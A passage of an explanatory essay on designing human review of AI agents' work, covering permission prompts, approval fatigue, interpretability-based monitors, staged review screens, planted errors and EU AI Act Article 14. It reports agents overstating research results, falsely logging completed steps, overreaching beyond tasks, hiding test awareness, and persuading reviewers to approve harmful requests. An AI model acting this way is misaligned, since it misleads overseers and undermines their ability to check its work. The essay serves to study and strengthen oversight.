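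A developer who approves commands at work seldom has time to read a full chain of thought and may see only a summary. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that a separate model could summarize or clean up the reasoning before users saw it, so that the original would not need to be presentable. But a summary is written for a reader and may omit an important sentence, so a person or another model still has to read the original.

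### Reading what the model didn't write

If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, the next place to look is inside them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is shifting towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

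*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for turning a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of a list, and a second copy uses only that description to estimate the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

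Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A reviewer could not have learned this from the model's actions, messages or reasoning.

The training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy and doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so a description could presumably include an invented detail that the second copy ignores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, so nobody can yet check a description against a complete account.

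A reviewer should therefore use a translation as a lead. If a translation suggests that the agent knows a colleague still uses a branch, the developer can look at that branch on the server. If it suggests nothing unusual, the developer has learned very little. The Google episode gives developers good reason to fear that the translations would become less informative too if they trained models against what the translations reveal.

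### When the work is an argument

A review interface can hide the agent's argument when the reviewer has something else to approve, such as a command. A research report or a safety analysis has no such separate thing to approve. Without the reasoning, the reviewer has only tables and code, and must decide whether the conclusion follows from them.

Reviewers will see a lot of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

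*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort produced 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI could recognize the exaggeration because it had a number to compare with the claims, which a reviewer who had only the write-up would lack.

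In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

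The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. If anything, the agents gave up their more marketable claims too readily. The problem was their conclusions. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model is working with data unlike the data it was built for. It tried six measures based on the model's internal workings. None gave an advantage, and the agent presented this as a general negative finding. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed signals to the absence of any usable signal "a huge leap".

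The reports were also very hard to read. The other reviewer, David Africa, called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. In one self-review, the agent complained of a 40-line block "that argues with hypothetical reviewers". In their final reports, both agents cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient AI reviewer, although their own reviews had never recommended acceptance.

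The study covered two papers, though a second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. They had spent months on those questions, which few reviewers of AI research will have done. A less expert reader might have mistaken the hedging for rigour.

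### Making a report easier to check

Rerunning the experiments is one remedy for overstated results. It works best if the reviewer chooses what to rerun, preferably on data the agent hasn't used. If a report has 20 results and two are wrong, rerunning five at random finds at least one error about 45% of the time. Starting with the results the conclusion depends on should do better.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, rerunning the analysis would not have saved the reviewers much work. The agent supplied a single script that reproduced every result, but its paper was still a clear reject because the results didn't support the conclusion.

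Breaking the report into separate claims helps to find that kind of mistake. The report on the six measures might become:

1. The agent tested these six measures.
2. It calculated each one correctly.
3. None gave an advantage on these datasets.
4. Therefore no measure of this kind would help.

A program can confirm the first claim, and a rerun can settle most of the second and third. The fourth is the argument, and the reviewer has to read it and think about it. With the claims laid out, even a non-expert might ask why six failures should rule out a seventh. The AI reviewers had raised this point, but they listed it among many minor complaints, and the agent gave all the complaints similar weight. A list of claims should therefore show which ones the conclusion depends on.

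The list also needs to include what the agent tried and abandoned. Otherwise the report could leave out an experiment that contradicted its conclusion, even if every claim in it is true. The application can get these attempts from its log of the agent's work, so that the agent doesn't decide which failures to report.

Another approach is to train models to write work that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a weaker model, the verifier, judged them. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

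The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models on approval. The results probably differ because this verifier learned from the correct answers and a steady supply of convincing errors.

The training had two drawbacks. A model trained only to get the right answer was more accurate, though its solutions were harder to follow. People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, so the same process produced a model that was good at misleading them. A developer would have to be very sure it was not releasing that model by mistake.

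Research reports don't come with known answers. The later experiment by Kenton and colleagues trained without them and lost only a little accuracy, but it also used mathematics problems, which have definite solutions. In open-ended research, a model could make its work easier to check just by claiming less. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did much the same under criticism, producing a more honest paper that still didn't answer the question.

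### Considerations the reviewer had missed

A final objection to withholding arguments is that people learn from them. Suppose an AI proposes that a clinic move patients who miss two appointments to the end of the waiting list. The reviewer sees the rule and good evidence that it would shorten the queue, but doesn't see the AI's note that the rule would most hurt people who can't leave work. The reviewer may never think of this alone, and checking the queue data won't reveal it.

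Good's theorem doesn't account for this loss because it assumes the judge already has a list of everything that might be true. A person who has never considered a possibility can't look for evidence about it.

The objection is strongest on questions of value. A claim like "the user approved this" is only as credible as the record supporting it, but a moral consideration doesn't depend on who raised it. Once the reviewer has heard that the rule would penalize people with inflexible jobs, they can judge how much that matters.

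These are also the questions where persuasion is hardest to detect. An AI trying to get the rule approved could mention only the sicker patients who would be treated sooner, a valid consideration, and leave out the people who would lose their places. No later test would reveal a false approval, because there is no agreed right answer. Most of the policy debates in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI so persuasive were of this kind.

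That experiment also offers a partial solution. The AI's advantage over practised debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. A review interface could therefore show each of the AI's considerations in one plain sentence, leave out its verdict, and include an independent critic's considerations against the proposal. This keeps most of the information and removes much of the volume that seems to make the AI persuasive.

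For some moral arguments, a one-sentence summary may leave out the step that makes them convincing. The reviewer then has to read the whole argument, followed by a reply from someone who disagrees. That takes time, but a decision about a clinic's waiting-list policy can usually be put off until next week, unlike a decision about a command on a full server.

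## How should a review screen present an AI's work?

Most permission prompts are dull. An agent asks to run a test, install a package, then run the test again, and the developer clicks "approve" each time. After enough of these, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and fatigue is one possible explanation.

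That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless, because most requests are harmless and a good reviewer should accept most of them. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 98%. A reviewer who accepts 93% refuses 70, which might include all 20 harmful ones or none of them. Anthropic's later study is better evidence of poor review, because its testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

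Developers also say their attention fades. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Some users accepted that risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

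Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who handled routine actions | Average prompts | Overreaching requests approved |
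|---|---|---|
| The participant | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model | 10 | 46.1% |
| Rules the participant wrote | 10.9 | 66.8% |

When a model handled the routine actions, seven of the ten remaining prompts were for overreach, yet people were no stricter. Those who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their rules determined which prompts they saw, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. In the group that decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls to 32%.

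These participants spent about eight seconds on each action and finished in a few minutes, so they can't have been as tired as a developer at the end of the day, but they still approved a lot of overreach. A good screen therefore has to help people see what is wrong with a request, as well as interrupt them less.

### What will run, and who says so

A simple improvement is to show the exact command and the agent's description of it in separate boxes, or to drop the description. A reviewer who reads only "remove stale branches" is approving a claim about the command, and the computer will run the command even if the description is wrong.

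According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current use consist of a raw command on a single line. People often can't tell what the command does. For example, "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the reported problem.

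The application can help by working out the effects itself. In the branch case, it could write "deletes 40 branches on the shared server; three changed this week" beneath the command. The best evidence is the earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which observed effects greatly reduced the harm that an automated approver let through, but nobody has shown that people benefit as much. The application also has to try the command in a safe copy first, which it can't do for actions such as emailing a customer.

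A screen that combines a command, a list of effects, a user's message and an agent's comment should mark who wrote each line, because a reviewer may believe an agent's comment that is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A participant was ordering food through an agent that used a web browser, and believed the agent when it wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two.

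Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. A requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed in its reasoning to have met it, even if the claim was false. Twelve people judged finished tasks with this display and with the ordinary log. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference far too small to mean much in a study of this size. When they spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log.

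The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to this false confidence. A green tick looks like the application's own finding, so the screen should reserve it for what the application has checked and label the rest as the agent's claims. This study didn't test such labels. In the earlier experiments on political persuasion, labelling text as AI-written had little effect, so authorship labels will probably help only if they lead the reviewer to check something. Labels also give the reviewer more to read.

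### Deciding before seeing the advice

Even worthless advice can change how people see the evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared photographs of possible suspects with a photograph of a criminal. They judged a face to be more similar to the criminal's if facial recognition software had supposedly given it a high score, although the scores were random.

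One protection is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a system for finding lesions in patients' eyes that shows its results only after the ophthalmologist has submitted an assessment. The doctor then has an independent judgement to compare with the AI's.

The best-known test of this approach is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested an answer and explained it. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: answering before they saw the advice, waiting for it, or asking for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and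 colleagues, 2026) takes this experiment as its starting point.

| | Right, all questions | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 57% | 27% |

The designs more than tripled the number of right answers when the AI was wrong, with no measurable loss overall. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than just having to wait. People also found these designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they did worst when the AI was wrong.

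Deciding first can also make people stick to their mistakes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested advice on urgent medical cases, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. When correct advice appeared after a participant had already chosen the wrong answer, the participant kept that answer in 51 of 66 instances. The study didn't require anyone to answer early, so those who did may have been unusually sure of themselves.

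People who form their own judgement first can still be influenced by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own assessment gave the AI's recommendation about half the weight in their final assessment. They gave it more weight under time pressure, which is when most approvals happen.

An approval prompt can hide the agent's reasons but not its recommendation, because the request itself shows what the agent proposes to do. The screen could ask the developer which branches they expect to lose before showing the agent's list, though few people would put up with this for every command.

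A short question about the agent's assumptions may be more practical. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and others about what would happen if one of its steps changed. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both kinds did not help more and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking users which design they like is a poor way to choose one.

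In the branch case, the screen could ask whether the developer meant "old branches" to include those on the shared server.

### Releasing information in stages

Forensic laboratories use a more elaborate version of deciding first. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, so the laboratory can't hide the print altogether. But an examiner who sees the print first may start to find its features in a smudged mark.

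*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene mark alone and records the result, along with their confidence in each part of it, before seeing the suspect's print. They may revise the analysis afterwards within limits. A laboratory might restrict the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not remove any. If an examiner wants to change something they had been sure of, another examiner who doesn't know the first result might have to review it.

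The limits exist because a written record of a change doesn't show whether new insight or bias caused it. An expanded version of the method applies to other kinds of expert work. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that this version puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

A review screen would show the user's instruction and the command first, then the application's record of the branches, then any critic's note, and last the agent's explanation. The reviewer would record a provisional decision before reading the explanation. Dror and colleagues restrict later changes to a decision in both directions, but a screen for AI work could follow the earlier rule that an agent's text may count against an action but never for it. After reading the explanation, the reviewer could change an approval to a refusal, but if it made them want to reverse a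 confident refusal, the request would go to someone else.

Direct tests of these procedures have been disappointing. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, found that putting case information in a better order did not protect people from bias when they assessed the risk posed by offenders. After other researchers questioned the test's validity, Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that theirs was an initial study and that the method is still promising. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, found that hiding case information from people who compared fingerprints and shoe prints had no effect.

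There is decent evidence that irrelevant information biases people, but much weaker evidence that controlling the order in which they see information fixes the problem. The procedure also takes time.

### A cap on the AI's text

Limiting what reaches an overseer also comes up in work on iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI on questions too hard for one person to judge. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of an AI answer them, and training teaches the AI to reproduce the combined result. One worry is that text somewhere in these answers will mislead the person.

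Researchers have considered a "low-bandwidth overseer", who sees only a very short message at a time, so that there are few enough possible messages to test. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a team could check in advance how reviewers respond to each one. If an agent can instead write 200 words using a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible messages. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test.

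Real review screens can't be that strict, but they can set a word limit. The evidence for word limits is indirect, from the earlier experiments in which they restrained both AI persuaders and trained critics. The limit should cover everything one person reads in a day, because an agent allowed only 40 words per prompt still delivers 8,000 words over 200 prompts.

A word limit doesn't prevent short falsehoods such as "The user approved this", so it works best when the AI's statement has to point to something in the record. Splitting work into small pieces can also hide their combined effect. If an agent asks to delete 40 branches one at a time, each request looks minor, and a reviewer who sees only the current one won't notice that the project is losing all its old work. The application should therefore show a running total.

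### Two reviewers who know different things

Another option is to give two people different information. Forensic scientists call this compartmentalization. *Biased and Biasing*, a later paper by Dror, recommends that the investigator who collects fingerprints at a crime scene should not also compare them in the laboratory, because the investigator has learned too much about the case. Similarly, a second examiner who checks a result should not know what the first one concluded. In 2024, an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a finding, because that examiner already knew the first one's conclusions.

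Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of harmful requests, and either can stop a request. If their errors are independent, both miss only 16%. Now suppose the second reviewer can see that the first approved, and half the time goes along with it without checking. The share that gets past both rises to 28%, because the second reviewer now misses 70% of what the first one missed:

0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28

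If one person reads the agent's explanation and another makes the decision, the reader should pass on only claims the decision-maker can check, such as the location of a backup. A summary in the reader's own words could repeat the agent's persuasive arguments, which would sound more trustworthy coming from a colleague.

A second reviewer doubles the work and increases false rejections. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and either can block a request, almost 10% of harmless requests are refused.

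### What a staged screen might gain

A team can combine several of these ideas in a staged screen. At the first look, the reviewer sees the command and the evidence but not the AI's explanation. If anything seems wrong, the reviewer holds the request and reads the explanation at a second look. The following numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 requests, 20 are harmful. A reviewer who sees everything at once spends 15 seconds per request, or 250 minutes in total, and misses eight of the harmful ones. With the staged screen, the first look also takes 250 minutes, but the reviewer misses only four. The reviewer then holds the other 16, along with 60 harmless requests, and spends a minute on each, which adds 76 minutes. During this second look, the AI's explanation persuades the reviewer to release some of the 16 harmful requests.

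| | Everything shown | Staged, 2 released | Staged, 5 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at first look | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrongly released at second look | – | 2 | 5 |
| Total false approvals | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Minutes | 250 | 326 | 326 |

With two wrong releases, the staged screen prevents two false approvals but takes 76 more minutes of work. That is worth the time if one of those approvals would have deleted a production database, but not if both would have deleted temporary files. With four wrong releases, the extra time gains the team nothing. With five, the staged screen is worse than showing everything from the start.

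The second look is meant to approve the 60 harmless requests that the reviewer held. A team that refused everything the reviewer held would finish in 250 minutes with four false approvals, but it would also refuse those 60 requests. An agent can often find another way to do the job after a refusal, so refusing all held requests may be the better choice for some kinds of work.

The AI's explanation could plausibly win over five of 16 correct reviewers. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a lone consultant defending a falsehood talked people out of the right answer about half the time. At that rate, reviewers would release eight harmful requests on the second look, bringing the total to 12. Those participants had a conversation with the consultant about COVID-19, so a short explanation of a command might persuade fewer reviewers. But a second look that consists of reading a one-sided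 argument is still risky.

Showing an opposing explanation beside the AI's own might help. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a model that was wrong about eight of the 20 reviews. When participants also saw a second model's explanation for the opposite answer, they followed the first model's mistakes less often, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. Listing a single model's evidence for and against was less effective. But the study used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and in practice a second model would often make the same mistake as the first. A safer rule is to release a held request only if the explanation leads the reviewer to a fact in the record that answers the original doubt.

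The assumption that hiding the explanation halves the misses at the first look is also rather optimistic. The DeepMind fact-checking results suggest that misses would fall from eight to about five, and evidence helped practised reviewers less.

### Planting errors to measure false approvals

To choose between these designs, a team needs to know how many harmful requests reviewers approve, and ordinary records don't show this. Harmful requests are rare, and when a reviewer approves one, often nobody notices. The team can measure the number by planting requests it knows are harmful and setting the application to block them even if the reviewer clicks "approve".

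In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who worked on Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that passed all the checks supplied with the task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

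Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have revealed very little. The time they spent was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs actually performed. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement could have come from the feedback or just from practice. The result still suggests that teams should tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

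Reviewers may stay more vigilant only briefly after seeing an AI fail. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These samples are very small, but if the pattern is real, an annual training exercise won't keep reviewers alert, and teams should plant errors throughout ordinary work.

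The results also show the limits of adding a second reviewer. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Two people working independently on the hardest task would both fail to fix a given defect about 85% of the time.

Adding 20 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 requests takes a reviewer only five more minutes, at 15 seconds each. But 20 are too few to estimate the rate of false approval precisely. If a reviewer approves eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. With 80 approvals out of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. A team comparing two screens would have to pool results from many days or many reviewers, and assign the screens at random.

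The planted requests also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize the tests. In particular, each should come with the best explanation the agent can write for it. If a team plants a dangerous command with no explanation, it will measure how well its reviewers read commands, but not whether the AI can persuade them to approve a dangerous one.

### What European law will require

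Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Companies must provide the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

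None of this applies yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the obligations start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

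Being aware of automation bias may not protect reviewers much, since warnings didn't prevent over-reliance in the DeepMind study. Article 14 sets no limit on false approvals and doesn't require anyone to measure them with planted errors. It also wouldn't normally cover a coding agent that asks to delete some branches, so the companies that build and use the agent decide how to design its review screen.
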